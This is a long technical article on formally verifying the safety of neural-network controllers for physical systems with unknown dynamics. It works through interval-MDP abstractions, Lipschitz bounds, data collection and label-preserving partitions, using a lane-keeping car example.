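# Verifying the safety of learned controllers with finite abstractions when the dynamics are unknown

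## The verification problem and the finite model that answers it

A learned controller is a program, most often a neural network, that has been trained to read the state of a physical system and return a control input. Verifying its safety means computing a guaranteed bound on the probability that the system avoids dangerous states while the controller runs it. Classical methods start from the equations of motion, but for many real systems nobody has usable ones. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the available models are often either too simple to be complete or too complex to be useful. One way forward is to divide the state space into finitely many regions, estimate from recorded data how the system moves between them, and do the probability calculation on the resulting finite model, which control theorists call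 an abstraction.

### The question, with a car as the example

A car drives along a straight lane. At fixed intervals, a sensor measures its offset x from the lane centre in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. A trained network takes x as input and returns a steering input u. Gusts and ruts also affect the car's motion. An offset of more than 2 metres to either side is unsafe. A realistic state would also include the car's heading and speed, because its next position depends on them, but we treat x as the whole state to keep the arithmetic simple.

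In general form, the system moves from one measurement to the next by the rule

x⁺ = f(x, u, noise),

where x is the current state, x⁺ its successor, and the noise a fresh random draw at every step, independent of earlier draws and always from the same distribution. The controller is a fixed function π, so u = π(x). System and controller together form the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, π(x), noise). The question is then: starting from x₀, how probable is it that none of the states x₀, x₁, …, x_h is unsafe? The number of steps h is the horizon, and the probability asked for is the safety probability.

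*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) treats both f and the noise distribution as unknown, apart from a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far apart two nearby states can land after one step under the same input and noise. The paper assumes that the labelling is fully known, so the engineer can tell whether a safety proposition such as "inside the lane" is true in any given state. In the car example, this only requires comparing |x| with 2, but the engineer cannot say in advance where a car at x = 1.3 will be one step later.

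### Why the continuous problem resists an exact answer

Suppose for a moment that f and the noise distribution were known after all. The safety probability then follows from a calculation that runs backwards in time, which Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, derive for a fixed policy. Let V_k(x) be the probability that a system in state x at step k is safe then and at every later step up to h. At the last step

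V_h(x) = 1 if x is safe, and 0 otherwise,

and for every earlier step

V_k(x) = 1_safe(x) · ∫ V_{k+1}(y) T(dy | x, π(x)).

Here 1_safe(x) is 1 if the state x is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and T(dy | x, u) is the probability that the successor of x under input u falls in a tiny region around y. The integral averages the probability of staying safe from each possible successor, weighted by how likely that successor is. V₀(x₀) is the probability that the system stays safe when it starts at x₀.

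The formula is exact, but it can rarely be evaluated exactly. Each V_k is a function on a continuum, so every backward step requires infinitely many values, one for each offset between −2 and 2. A closed form for V_k would avoid this, but Schmid and Lygeros say that closed forms typically do not exist for nonlinear stochastic systems. Even if the car obeyed a linear rule with normally distributed noise, the probability of surviving one step would be a difference of two values of the normal distribution function, and the second backward step would require an integral of that difference with no elementary solution. A neural network inside π makes the integrand far more irregular. In this problem f is also unknown, so T is not available to integrate against.

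Finitely many regions make the calculation possible, because a sum over regions takes the place of the integral. Schmid and Lygeros credit this step to work by Abate and colleagues from 2008. In the lane example the regions, or cells, are

- A = [−2, −1)
- B = [−1, 0)
- C = [0, 1)
- D = [1, 2]
- U, everything outside.

Every state in A, B, C and D is safe, and every state in U is unsafe. This partition is label-preserving, meaning that all states in the same cell make the same propositions true.

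Ordinary numerical software also replaces integrals with sums, but Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, distinguish this from abstraction. A numerical scheme approximates V_k, often with no guarantee of correctness, whereas an abstraction must have a proven relation to the original system so that a result on the finite model carries over. In both cases, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten cells per variable, the lane needs ten cells and a system with six variables needs a million.

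### Three finite models

Three kinds of finite model recur in this field, each extending the one before. A small example merges B and C into one state, called middle, and A and D into another, called edge. U is the third state, called outside. The example's numbers are invented.

| From | Steering | To middle | To edge | To outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | gentle | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| edge | gentle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
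| edge | hard | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| outside | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A Markov chain consists of a finite set of states and, for each state, one probability distribution over the next state, regardless of earlier states. Without the row for hard steering, the table is a Markov chain. The state outside leads only to itself, because a car that has left the lane has failed even if it later comes back. The backward calculation now takes a few multiplications. With one step to go, a car at the edge is safe with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and a car in the middle with probability 1. With two steps to go, the probability at the edge is 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.87.

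In a Markov decision process, or MDP, each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. The full table is an MDP because a car at the edge can steer gently or hard. A policy is a rule that picks the actions. The better action at the edge depends on the time left. Gentle steering is better with one step to go (0.9 against 0.88), but hard steering is better with two (0.88 against 0.87), because a car that survives it is back in the middle. Fixing a policy removes the choice and leaves a Markov chain, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls the induced chain. The paper treats evaluating a policy and model checking that chain as the same task.

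Neither model fits the car yet. Offsets of 0.1 and 0.9 both lie in cell C, but a net shift of a quarter of a metre to the right moves the car into D only from 0.9. The probability of moving from C to D therefore depends on the car's offset, and ranges between its least and greatest values over all offsets in C. The sequence of cells that the car visits is in general not a Markov chain.

An interval MDP deals with this by giving each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single number. In the example, gentle steering at the edge might lead to the middle with probability in [0.5, 0.7], back to the edge with probability in [0.2, 0.4], and outside with probability in [0.05, 0.15]. Hard steering might have ranges of [0.83, 0.93] for the middle and [0.07, 0.17] for outside. Suppose a car in the middle still cannot leave the lane in one step. An imagined opponent,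 the adversary (Suilen and colleagues call it nature), can pick any probabilities within these ranges that add up to 1 for each state and action.

Suppose a car at the edge always steers gently and has two steps to go. The adversary assigns the highest allowed probability, 0.15, to outside and the lowest allowed, 0.5, to the middle, which leaves 0.35 for the edge. In the worst case, the car survives the last step with probability 1 from the middle and 0.85 from the edge, so the lower bound is 0.5 · 1 + 0.35 · 0.85, or about 0.80. The most favorable probabilities give an upper bound of about 0.94. The Markov chain's 0.87 must lie between these bounds because its transition probabilities are within the intervals.

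Nazeri and colleagues use the version in which the adversary may choose again each time the same state and action come up. This is the right rule for cells because the car may enter C at 0.1 on one visit and at 0.9 on the next. If the intervals contain the true probabilities for every state in every cell, the adversary can reproduce the real car's behavior. The lowest safety probability over all the adversary's choices is therefore a sound bound, meaning that it never exceeds the real safety probability as long as the assumptions hold.

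Intervals can represent both uncertainty about the parameters of a decision problem and variation among detailed states grouped into one. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced the model for both purposes in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*. An abstraction built from data has both, because its estimates come from finitely many observations and its cells are coarse. Reducing the variation within each cell requires smaller cells, while reducing the sampling error requires more observations.

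### From known models to data

Finite abstractions of stochastic systems were first developed for systems with known models. The survey by Lavaei and colleagues covers mainly that tradition. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026) observe in *DARSY* that its software (FAUST², StocHy, AMYTISS, SySCoRe and IMPaCT, among others) needs an explicit and exact model of the dynamics. Later methods built abstractions from data. One of those listed by Samari and colleagues, from Jackson and colleagues in 2021, fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to partly unknown dynamics and then builds an interval MDP from the fit. Nazeri and colleagues do without the fitted model and bound the transition probabilities directly, using noisy records of state, input and next state along with a Lipschitz bound. DARSY implements that method in software and requires a simulator that the user can reset to chosen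 states. Its developers know of no earlier general-purpose tool for this purpose.

### Safety probability and confidence

Once data enter, the result contains two probabilities, and Samari and colleagues warn against confusing them.

Once the network, the starting offset and the horizon are fixed, only the disturbances determine whether a run stays in the lane. The safety probability is the long-run share of runs that do. It is a property of the car, so collecting data or even knowing f exactly would not change it.

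Confidence is the probability of drawing a data set for which the bound is valid. Engineers record only finitely many transitions, and by chance too many of them may come from calm conditions. The calculation may then return a bound that is too high, and the error may not be detectable from the data.

The usual form of a result nests one inside the other: with confidence 1 − β, the safety probability is at least ρ. In symbols,

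P_data { P_noise { x₀, …, x_h all safe } ≥ ρ } ≥ 1 − β.

Suppose ρ = 0.95, β = 0.01 and the horizon is 50 steps. The statement then means that, in the long run, the procedure returns a number no greater than the true safety probability for at least 99% of data sets. For our data set, it returned 0.95. If the true safety probability is at least that high, at least 95% of runs stay in the lane for all 50 steps.

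For a fixed controller, the true safety probability is an unknown constant. If ρ were also chosen beforehand, the inner inequality would be either true or false, regardless of the data. But ρ is calculated from the data, so it varies from one data set to the next. Badings and colleagues set up their problem this way, treating the lower bound as something to compute. They add that no method working from a finite sample can avoid the outer probability, but that the user can set it very close to 1. Setting it closer to 1 requires either wider intervals, which lower ρ, or more data.

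Suppose the car's true safety probability is 0.90. Ten times as much data could, for example, raise ρ from 0.70 to 0.85 or support a higher confidence, but it would not change how often the car leaves the lane.

### Verifying a controller or computing a new one

Most work on data-driven abstractions addresses synthesis, which takes only the system and the specification and computes a controller that maximises the probability of meeting the specification. Verification instead assesses how safe a given controller is. Nazeri and colleagues' synthesis algorithm chooses actions on the interval MDP against the adversary, then translates them into inputs for the real system, and the guarantee holds for the resulting policy. Badings and colleagues describe DARSY as a tool for verification and synthesis, but the problem they formally pose is to find a policy and a lower bound on its probability of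 meeting the specification.

The difference matters to anyone who already has a trained network. In the MDP above, the best policy from the edge over two steps achieves 0.88, and a network that always steers gently achieves 0.87. In realistic systems the gap can be any size. A synthesised policy can have a certificate of 0.99 while the trained network leaves the lane on half its runs. Schmid and Lygeros also treat the minimum over all policies, which is a lower bound for every controller, including the trained network. This bound is rarely useful, because the policies for the car include one that steers straight off the road.

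Whether a published bound concerns a given controller depends on where the controller appears in the problem statement. In verification, the controller is an input, so each cell of the finite model has a single action, "do what the network does", and only the adversary has a choice left. Samari and colleagues call the result an interval Markov chain, which is an interval MDP with one action per state. The network may still steer differently at 0.1 and at 0.9 within the same cell, so the single action generally stands for a range of steering inputs.

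## What must be assumed and what data to collect

Each cell contains infinitely many states, and engineers can test only finitely many of them. A bound for the whole cell therefore requires an assumption about the untested states as well as data from the tested ones.

### Why samples alone cannot cover a cell

Suppose for a moment that there are no gusts and that the steering stays at one fixed input, so each offset has exactly one successor. An engineer tests two offsets in cell C = [0, 1). The car moves from 0.2 to 0.18 and from 0.8 to 0.72. The rule x⁺ = 0.9x fits both observations, but so does

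x⁺ = 0.9x − 20(x − 0.2)(x − 0.8),

because the extra term is zero at 0.2 and at 0.8. From x = 0.5, the first rule takes the car to 0.45 and the second takes it to 2.25, outside the lane.

A third test at 0.5 would settle this case, but no finite number of tests is enough in general. For any tested offsets x₁, …, x_n, the product (x − x₁)² ⋯ (x − x_n)² is zero at every tested offset and positive everywhere else. Adding a large enough multiple of this product to the rule sends the car off the road from any chosen untested offset and leaves the data unchanged. Assuming that the rule is smooth does not help, because both rules above have derivatives of every order. The engineer needs a numerical bound on how fast the successor can change between tested offsets. Badings and colleagues likewise say that a sound abstraction from finitely many observations requires knowledge about the regularity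 of the dynamics.

That knowledge can be about something other than steepness, such as monotonicity, which Samari and colleagues list among the structural properties that can support a guarantee. If the successor never decreases as the offset increases, a car at 0.5 must end up between 0.18 and 0.72. However, many systems are not monotone, and a Lipschitz bound is the more common assumption.

### The Lipschitz bound

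A system satisfies the bound if there is a constant L_X such that

|f(x₁, u, η) − f(x₂, u, η)| ≤ L_X · |x₁ − x₂|

for all states x₁ and x₂, every input u and every noise value η. Nazeri and colleagues add a term L_U · |u₁ − u₂| on the right for pairs of transitions whose inputs also differ. Both constants describe the system alone, and the steepness of the neural network is a separate matter.

With L_X = 1.2, the second rule above is impossible, because its slope reaches 20.9 within C. Every offset in C is within 0.3 of a tested one, so its successor is within 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 of either 0.18 or 0.72. The two tests therefore show that a car anywhere in C will have its next offset between −0.18 and 1.08.

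Gusts prevent the engineer from combining recorded transitions in this way, because the inequality applies to two states under the same noise value, and each transition comes from a different gust of unknown strength. A single transition still gives information about the rest of its cell. If a car at 0.5 moves to 0.7, then under the same gust a car starting anywhere else in C would have landed within 1.2 · 0.5 = 0.6 of 0.7, so between 0.1 and 1.3. This range is the enclosure of the observed successor.

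The same constant L_X must hold for every noise value, which can rule out unbounded noise. In the system x⁺ = (1 + η)x, the noise multiplies the state, and the slope for a given η has magnitude |1 + η|. If η follows a normal distribution, this magnitude can be arbitrarily large, so no finite L_X exists. Cutting off the tails of the distribution makes L_X finite, and Badings and colleagues use a truncated normal distribution in all three DARSY benchmarks with multiplicative noise. The bound also excludes dynamics with sudden jumps, such as a wheel that either clears a kerb or bounces off it depending on a millimetre of offset.

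The engineer also cannot pick a huge constant just to be safe. With L_X = 5, the enclosure in the example extends 2.5 metres to either side of the observed successor. That is wider than the whole lane, so the observation is almost useless.

### Where the constant can come from

The most direct source of L_X is physics. If engineers know that the car obeys x⁺ = ax + bu + η, and that a lies between 0.9 and 1.05 for every permitted load and tyre pressure, then L_X = 1.05 is valid for any such a. With several state variables, a separate constant for each pair can give tighter bounds than a single number. Badings and colleagues supply four constants for a pendulum. A difference of d in the angle changes the next angle by at most 1.15d and the next angular velocity by at most 1.5d, while the factors for a difference in angular velocity are 0.1 and 1.0. They precomputed these constants for a simulator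 whose equations they had written themselves, so their experiments test the method with valid constants, but not how a user would find them for a machine whose equations are unknown.

A second source is a parametric model with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. The engineer draws parameter values from the prior, calculates the Lipschitz constant for each and takes the largest. After 1,000 independent draws, the engineer can be about 99.3% confident that at most 0.5% of the prior's probability lies on systems with a larger constant. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prior, and it does not cover a defect in the real car to which the prior assigns no probability.

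The remaining source is the data. The obvious estimate is the steepest slope between any two samples. Without noise, this can never exceed the true constant, but it can fall far below it. In the two-point example it is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, while the true constant might be 20.9. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) adapts the estimate to bounded measurement errors:

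L̂ = max over pairs of (|y_j − y_k| − 2ε_v) / (‖s_j − s_k‖ + 2ε_s), or 0 if that is negative.

Here s is a measured input to the unknown function, y is the measured output, and ε_s and ε_v are the largest possible errors in each. Subtracting the errors in the numerator and adding them in the denominator keeps them from inflating the slope. The paper then uses a result from learning theory that N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) samples are enough for an error below ε with probability above 1 − δ, or 691 samples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. This error is the probability of drawing a point that violates the estimate, and it does not measure the size of the violation. The paper's conclusion that the estimate is close to the true constant requires a further assumption, because a narrow steep region may contain less than 1% of the points.

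Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be estimated unless every point has been sampled, since the constant is a supremum over the whole space. Despite the title, he constructs a lower confidence bound and proves that it converges to the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. He suggests using it as an estimate and lowering its confidence level so that it overshoots more often, but this does not make it an upper bound with a known error rate. He also estimates the constant for the mean of the noisy output, which can be smaller than a bound that holds for every noise value. In a system x⁺ = (1 + η)x with η equal to 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the mean has slope 1, while a bound that holds for every noise value must be at least 1.5.

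Other results have the same character:

- *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds the steepest observed slope up to the next value on a grid of candidates. With uniformly drawn samples, the estimate becomes valid after finitely many evaluations. How many depends on how often a random pair happens to reveal a steep part of the unknown function, so the user cannot tell when the moment has come.
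- *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) bounds the probability of missing the constant by more than δ with n uniform samples. The bound is 3 exp(−nκδ^(2q−1)), where q is the number of variables and κ depends on q. At δ = 0.1, each extra variable multiplies the required n by 100, before any change in κ. The result needs an additional assumption about the function, and the assumption has to exclude narrow spikes, or the two-point example would contradict it.
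- Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, propose a faster least-squares method that needs little prior knowledge of the function or the noise. It is consistent, so it approaches the true constant as data accumulate, but consistency alone does not certify the estimate from any particular data set.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, estimate a different constant, the steepest slope of the successor's probability density with respect to the current state. They draw states uniformly, generate one successor from each and compute the slope from a smooth density estimate fitted to these samples. Nazeri and colleagues cite this work as a way to estimate Lipschitz constants from samples, but this constant cannot replace L_X. If the noise is normal and additive,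 halving its standard deviation quadruples the density's constant and leaves L_X unchanged. The guarantee is also asymptotic, with an error that shrinks as n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples and d state variables. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 512 times as much with six.

Finite data can give a valid upper bound on the slope if the engineer can bound how quickly the slope changes. Suppose there is one state variable, no noise, and a second derivative of magnitude at most M. Between two neighbouring samples a distance h apart, the true slope must equal the measured slope somewhere, so it cannot exceed the measured slope by more than M · h anywhere between them. This guarantees the bound, but M has to come from outside the data, just as L_X did. Gaussian process methods also need a smoothness assumption.

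Sampling can still refute a proposed value of L_X. If the simulator allows a fixed random seed, the engineer can simulate one step from two nearby states under the same noise and compare the successors. If any pair violates the inequality, L_X is too small. Finding no violations among many pairs is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that L_X is large enough.

### The other assumptions

The method requires the full state. A camera that reports only the offset cannot distinguish a car at 1.3 heading for the edge from one at 1.3 heading back. The hidden heading looks like noise to the engineer, but it persists from one step to the next. The recorded states must also be accurate. Nazeri and colleagues call their observations noisy because gusts affected the motion, not because the sensor misread it.

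Assuming independent, identically distributed noise rules out a crosswind that lasts ten seconds, unless the wind's strength is included in the state. Including it adds a dimension to the partition and another quantity to measure. The dynamics must also stay the same between data collection and use, an assumption that worn tyres, a heavier load or a software update to the network can break. Because the model has discrete steps, a car that leaves the lane and returns between two measurements counts as safe.

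Finally, a finite partition with small cells can cover only a bounded region. Badings and colleagues let the user choose a box and treat every exit from it as a violation. The lane is a natural range for the offset, but the engineer has to choose one for speed, and a run that leaves that range counts as a failure even if the car stays in its lane. Counting such runs as failures can lower the bound but cannot make it unsound.

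### Access to the system

Published methods differ in how much control over the system they require. For systems of the form x⁺ = f(x, u) + w, the method in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires sampling f without noise and w on its own, as well as knowing a constant such as the Lipschitz constant. In return, the same noise samples can be used for every cell, because w has the same distribution everywhere. Noise-free sampling is possible in a simulator, where disturbances such as wind can be switched off, but not on a test track. In their later paper on unknown dynamics, Nazeri and colleagues call separate sampling an often unrealistic assumption. They also describe work by Gracia and colleagues that assumes even more, treating only the disturbance as unknown.

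The later paper and DARSY do not need a record of the noise value that produced each transition, though DARSY still needs its resettable simulator to start each transition from a chosen state. Zhang and colleagues describe their data as sampled trajectories, but their algorithm for the Lipschitz constant also starts from freely chosen states.

Logs of the running controller are the weakest form of access, but for a physical machine they are often the only one. Nazeri and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Lavaei, Soudjani, Frazzoli and Zamani that builds finite models from noisy trajectories, with guarantees only for finite horizons. A finite horizon is enough to check whether a car stays in its lane for 50 steps. Badings and colleagues say their own technique also works on a fixed set of experimental data, provided the noise samples behind the transitions are independent and identically distributed.

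### How to spread the samples

With a resettable simulator, the engineer can give every cell the same number of samples. DARSY's experiments start every sample at the centre of its cell, which minimizes the distance to the farthest state in the cell. In a cell one metre wide with L_X = 1.2, the enclosure extends 0.6 metres to each side. With starting points spread uniformly over the cell, it extends 0.9 metres on average.

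Nazeri and colleagues spread their starting points uniformly. They used 200 million transitions for 144 cells and a grid of 121 inputs, or about 11,500 for each combination. In DARSY's pendulum benchmark with bounded noise, the lower bound on the probability of success was 0.416 with 1,000 samples per cell and input and 0.992 with 100,000. With some 40,000 cells and three inputs, even 1,000 samples for each combination requires about 120 million transitions. A physical pendulum that produced ten usable transitions per second would need about 140 days to generate them. Verifying a fixed controller requires fewer transitions, because the engineer can apply only the network's own input in each cell, but collecting them would still take more than six weeks.

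DARSY splits the samples for each cell and input into two batches. It uses a small first batch to find roughly where the successors land, then counts how many successors in the second batch land in each cell of that area. It treats any that land elsewhere as exits from the box. Without this step, the upper bound would be above zero even for cells that no sample reached, and the adversary could exploit thousands of such transitions at once. The batches must be independent because the statistical bound assumes that the choice of cells did not depend on the outcomes being counted.

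A well-trained controller rarely brings the car near the edge of the lane, so its log contains few transitions from the dangerous cells, A and D. If a cell has no samples, its transition probabilities can be anything between 0 and 1, and the adversary will send the car straight off the road from there. Suppose the car starts in C, moves to D with probability 0.02 per step and otherwise stays in C. Without data from D, the lower bound on the probability of staying on the road for 50 steps is at most 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, even if the real car always recovers. More driving in the middle of the lane cannot raise the bound above that, so the engineer has to start test runs near the edge, with a safety driver or in a simulator.

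### Dependence within a log

Successive states in a log depend on each other because each transition starts where the last one ended. This dependence alone does not invalidate the counts. The method of Nazeri and colleagues requires independent noise draws but allows any starting states. The density estimate of Zhang and colleagues, however, requires independent, uniformly drawn states, which a log does not provide.

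More subtly, the number of visits to a cell can depend on what happened during them. Suppose a car in D leaves the lane with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stays in D, and that the recording stops when it leaves. The share of exits among the recorded steps of one such run averages about 0.26, not 0.1. If the engineer discards runs that ended off the road, the share is 0. The noise draws were independent in both cases, but their outcomes affected which draws ended up in the data.

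One remedy is to fix a number of visits per cell, M, before looking at the data, use only the first M visits to each cell, and make no claim about cells with fewer. The noise on those visits can then be treated as M independent draws. Another remedy is to make many independent runs and use only the first visit to each cell in each run. This discards most of the data, but the outcomes of the first visits remain independent because whether a run reaches a cell depends only on earlier noise.

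## Dividing the state space along the safety propositions

The engineer has to define the cells before counting visits to them. The engineer can choose most of the cell boundaries, but some must separate safe states from unsafe ones.

### One label per cell

A labelling function L maps each continuous state to the set of propositions that are true there. In the lane example, L(x) = {inside} if |x| ≤ 2, and L(x) is empty otherwise. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) defines propositions through regions of the state space, which can represent a speed limit as well as the position of an obstacle.

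A partition is label-preserving if L(x) = L(x′) for any two states x and x′ in the same cell. The cell and its state in the finite model both take this shared label. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) uses the term "proposition preserving" for this condition, while Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, use "R-respecting", where R is the collection of regions that matter to the task.

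Suppose the engineer had instead started the one-metre cells at −2.5, so that one of them is [1.5, 2.5). This cell contains both 1.7, which is in the lane, and 2.3, which is off the road. If the car enters the cell with probability 0.2, the probability that it has just left the lane could be anything from 0 to 0.2. More data would not narrow this range, because the counts only record which cell the car entered.

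The soundness proof also depends on every state in a cell having the same label. Nazeri and colleagues define a requirement as a set of label sequences, such as all sequences in which "inside" is true at every step. The proof relies on an adversary that reproduces the real system's movement from cell to cell. Because each cell has a single label, that adversary also produces every label sequence with the same probability as the real system. This last step fails if a cell contains states with different labels.

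### Building the partition

The construction has four steps, in roughly the order that *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (2021) gives:

1. Choose a bounded region, usually a box, that contains the states of interest.
2. Draw the boundaries of all propositions inside it. If two regions overlap, separate them into non-overlapping pieces. A wet area and a slope, for example, may give three pieces: wet only, sloping only, and both.
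3. Cut these pieces and the remaining space into boxes or other convex polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and no dents.
4. Add one state for everything outside the bounded region.

For the lane, the box is [−2, 2], and its ends are also the boundary of "inside". The labels require no further cuts, so a single cell covering the whole lane would be label-preserving, but the resulting bound would be nearly useless. If a car at the edge leaves the road with probability 0.15, the adversary can treat the car as being at the edge at every step, and the lower bound on the probability of staying inside for 50 steps falls to 0.85⁵⁰, or about 0.0003. The cuts at −1, 0 and 1 make the bound tighter. The engineer can move them, place some where the network's steering changes abruptly, or split cells after a first result.

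A second proposition restricts this freedom. Let "centred" be true when |x| ≤ 0.5, and let the requested cell width be one metre. DARSY, the tool by Badings and colleagues, places a grid line at every face of a labelled region, then divides each gap evenly so that no cell exceeds the requested width. In this example, the lines are at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. Each outer gap is 1.5 metres wide and becomes two cells of 0.75 metres, so the lane has five cells instead of four.

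Each point on a boundary between two cells must be assigned to one of them. If the noise has a probability density, the car lands exactly on a boundary with probability zero, and Nazeri and colleagues allow either assignment. The choice matters if, say, a barrier can hold the car at exactly x = 2. That offset is safe by definition, so it belongs to D.

In a two-dimensional example, a robot moves on a floor 10 metres wide and 6 metres deep, with a rectangular obstacle that covers [4, 5] × [2, 3.5]. The requested cell width is 2 metres. Extending the obstacle's sides across the floor gives vertical lines at 4 and 5 and horizontal lines at 2 and 3.5.

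| Direction | Gaps between lines (m) | Cells per gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 4, 1, 5 | 2, 1, 3 | 6 columns |
| Depth | 2, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 rows |

This division produces 24 cells, one of which covers exactly the obstacle. A plain 2-metre grid would have only 15 cells, but the cell containing the obstacle would also include 2.5 square metres of free floor.

Each side of an obstacle becomes a line across the whole floor, so it also adds cells far from the obstacle. Ten rectangles with no two sides in line give 20 lines in each direction, and so at least 441 cells, however coarse the requested grid. Axis-aligned lines also can't follow a diagonal wall. Nazeri and colleagues allow convex polytopes as cells, which can follow such a wall exactly, while DARSY accepts only regions made of axis-aligned boxes.

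The state added in the last step is absorbing, meaning it leads only to itself. For a safety requirement, the obstacle can be part of the same state, because hitting it and leaving the floor are both final failures. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) leaves obstacles out of the partition, so they fall into the absorbing region. The robot's finite model then has 23 ordinary states and one absorbing state. Merging the two kinds of failure doesn't change the safety probability, but the engineer can no longer tell from the model which kind is likely. Gracia and Lahijanian keep that information by extending the partition to every state reachable from the safe set in one step and making each unsafe cell a separate absorbing state.

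### Boundaries that do not fit the grid

Some methods, such as the one in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), require the goal and critical regions to be exact unions of cells. A round pillar can't meet this condition if the cells have flat sides. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) makes the same point about any region defined by a polynomial inequality and proposes a stricter labelling to compensate.

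The stricter labelling treats unsafe regions and goals differently:

- A cell counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.
- A cell counts as goal only if every state in it is in the goal.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) includes both rules in its definition of a conservative partition. Nazeri and colleagues state the same principle in their paper on additive noise, but their printed formula marks a cell as goal if it contains any goal state. An implementation should instead require every state in the cell to be in the goal.

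The size of the mismatch depends on the cells. A disc of radius 0.9 metres, centred on a corner of a square grid, has a true area of 2.54 square metres.

| Cell width (m) | Area counted as unsafe if the disc is an obstacle (m²) | Area counted as goal if the disc is a goal (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.125 | 3.00 | 2.06 |

A robot that passes just beside the pillar counts as having crashed, and a robot just inside the goal's edge counts as still on its way. Both errors can only lower the computed probability of success. With the opposite choices, a robot could scrape the pillar or stop short of the goal and still count as a success, so the lower bound might exceed the true probability.

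These labels are valid only for a lower bound. A robot 0.95 metres from the pillar's centre is safe, but on the coarsest grid it may be in a cell that counts as unsafe, where the finite model gives a safety probability of 0. That is a correct but uninformative lower bound, and it would be false as an upper bound. An engineer who wants to show that a controller is too dangerous needs an upper bound, and so has to reverse both rules, counting a cell as unsafe only if all of it is unsafe and as goal if any of it is in the goal.

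### From propositions to requirements over time

A requirement covers a whole run, while each proposition is true or false at a single moment. The simplest requirement, safety for h steps, is that the proposition "inside" holds at every step. Checking it takes no extra states in the finite model, only a count of the remaining steps.

Under a reach-avoid requirement, the robot must reach a goal without touching an obstacle on the way. Formally, there must be a step k ≤ h at which the state is in the goal, and no state from x₀ to x_k may be unsafe. The requirement does not restrict later states, so a robot that reaches the goal and then drives into the obstacle has still met it. A high reach-avoid probability therefore does not imply a high safety probability over the full horizon. Nor does a high safety probability imply a high reach-avoid probability, since a robot that never moves may stay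 safe without reaching the goal.

Other requirements depend on what happened earlier. In one of DARSY's benchmarks, a vehicle that has entered a wet area must cross a carpet before it reaches the goal. A cell next to the goal contains no record of whether the vehicle is wet. A finite automaton can keep track of this by updating its own state according to the label at each step. One version of this requirement needs four automaton states: dry, dripping, done and failed.

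| Current state | Label of the next cell | New state |
|---|---|---|
| dry | wet | dripping |
| dripping | carpet | dry |
| dry | goal | done |
| dripping | goal | failed |
| dry or dripping | obstacle or outside | failed |

Any other label leaves the automaton where it is, and done and failed are final.

Engineers usually state the requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next" and "until", and a program translates it into such a table. DARSY uses a tool called Spot for this and accepts formulas whose satisfaction can be confirmed after finitely many steps. Reaching a goal and staying in the lane for 50 steps both qualify, but staying in the lane forever doesn't, because no finite run can confirm it.

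The product of the automaton and the finite model has states (s, q), where s is a cell and q is an automaton state. If the finite model moves from s to s′, the pair moves to (s′, q′), where q′ is the automaton's new state after reading the label of s′. This move has the probability interval already estimated for the move from s to s′. Here too, each cell needs a single label, or q′ would be ambiguous. The requirement is now a question about reaching a pair in which q is an accepting state.

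For a map with 40 cells and one outside state, the product needs at most 84 states. Dry and dripping need 41 each, while done and failed need only one each because the cell no longer matters once the automaton reaches them. The product requires more computation but no more data, since the same transition data apply to every automaton state. With 127,500 cells and 1,000 samples per cell and input, DARSY built its interval MDP for a three-variable vehicle in 48.4 seconds, both for a plain reach-avoid task and for the one with the carpet. Computing a policy then took 39.3 seconds for the plain task and 175.4 seconds for the carpet task.

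A synthesised policy may steer differently depending on whether the vehicle is dripping, but a trained network that receives only the vehicle's state can't. In verification, the network's action in a cell is therefore the same for every automaton state.

### Motion between sampling instants

The automaton reads labels only at the sampling instants, so it misses a car that swings out to 2.03 and returns between two measurements. More data recorded only at the sampling instants cannot reveal such an excursion.

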